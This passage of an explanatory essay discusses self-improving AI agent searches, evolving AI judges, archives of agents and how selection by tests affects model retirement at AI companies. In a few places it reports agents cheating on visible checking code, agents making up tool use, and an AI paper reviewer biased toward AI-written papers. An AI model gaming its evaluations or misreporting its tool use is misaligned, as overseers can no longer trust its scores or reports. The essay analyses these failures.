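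Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and reported that such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes another system that keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding a test makes cheating harder but does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

An archive also can't undo a mistake that every version shares. All the agents in this experiment used the same language model, so every ancestor had its tendency to make up tool use, and the agents could only work around it.

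Even an archive that keeps every agent can preserve mistakes in its old scores. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which some of the judges are AI agents that also evolve. One judge stays fixed for a period, after which another judge takes over if it does better on examples with known answers, such as papers that people had accepted or rejected. The program then erases every score that depended on the old judge, much as Jefferson wanted laws to expire with each generation, but it keeps the agents and their work so the new judge can score them again. When Iacob and colleagues left the old scores in place, the ranking of agents hardly changed.

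This search produced an agent that solved 82.1 percent of difficult programming tasks it had not seen, compared with 75 percent for the agent from a search with a fixed standard. Part of the gain may come from the extra information a second judge supplies rather than from replacing judges.

### When selection removes useful dissent

The same experiments included AI reviewers of scientific papers. The reviewer from the search with a fixed standard accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by collecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 percent of each kind.

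This reviewer agreed with human decisions less often than the lenient one did. A search that selected only for agreement with people would have discarded it, even though it had corrected the bias. But people had accepted half of the human-written papers in the sample, and this reviewer rejected many of those. Equal acceptance rates also don't show that the AI-written papers were as good as the human-written ones.

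Deleting agents does more damage than ranking them low. If a biased judge gives some agents low scores, a later judge can find the error as long as the program keeps the agents' work. If the program deletes it, only the first judge's opinion remains. The surviving agents will all be ones that judge liked, so their agreement will look like evidence that the judge was right. The company in the earlier calculation, which is three times as likely to retire models that disagree with it, faces the same danger.

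Removing designs by age avoids this problem at the removal step, because the program discards the oldest designs whether or not they scored well. But in Real and colleagues' search, scores still decided which designs had children. A design that the test undervalued would leave no descendants and survive only as an entry in the list. The rule limits how long one lucky score can influence a search, but it does not make the test fairer.

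### From searches to released models

AI companies combine all three rules when they retire models on a schedule, store the weights and release only successors that pass their tests. The evidence from searches applies only partly to these companies.

The benefit that Real and colleagues found depends on training each network from scratch. Each child inherited a design but no weights, so its score came from new training. A company's new model may inherit its predecessor's weights or learn from its text, and can pick up a fault that way without the fault being tested again. The search also trained 20,000 small networks, enough for luck to average out. A company releases a few large models a year and can't afford to train each one several times to check whether a good result was luck.

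The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine were also easy to restore. Each consisted of a small amount of code, nobody outside the experiment relied on it, and the researchers could test any version again on the same tasks. By contrast, users adapt to a released model, and some of its faults appear only after months of use and don't show up in its stored scores. Restoring the old model also doesn't remove the newer one's writing from the web, and Le's experiments suggest that later models can pick up errors from it.

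Eicher's simulation is the furthest from real systems. The simulated beliefs act independently, their values are mostly fixed, and all the testers judge alike, whereas companies, customers and outside researchers use different tests and may notice different faults. Its figures are therefore not forecasts of how many harmful tendencies real models will have, but the mechanism needs much weaker assumptions. If a test can't distinguish a harmful tendency from a good one, selecting models by that test will not remove the harmful one, however strict the selection.
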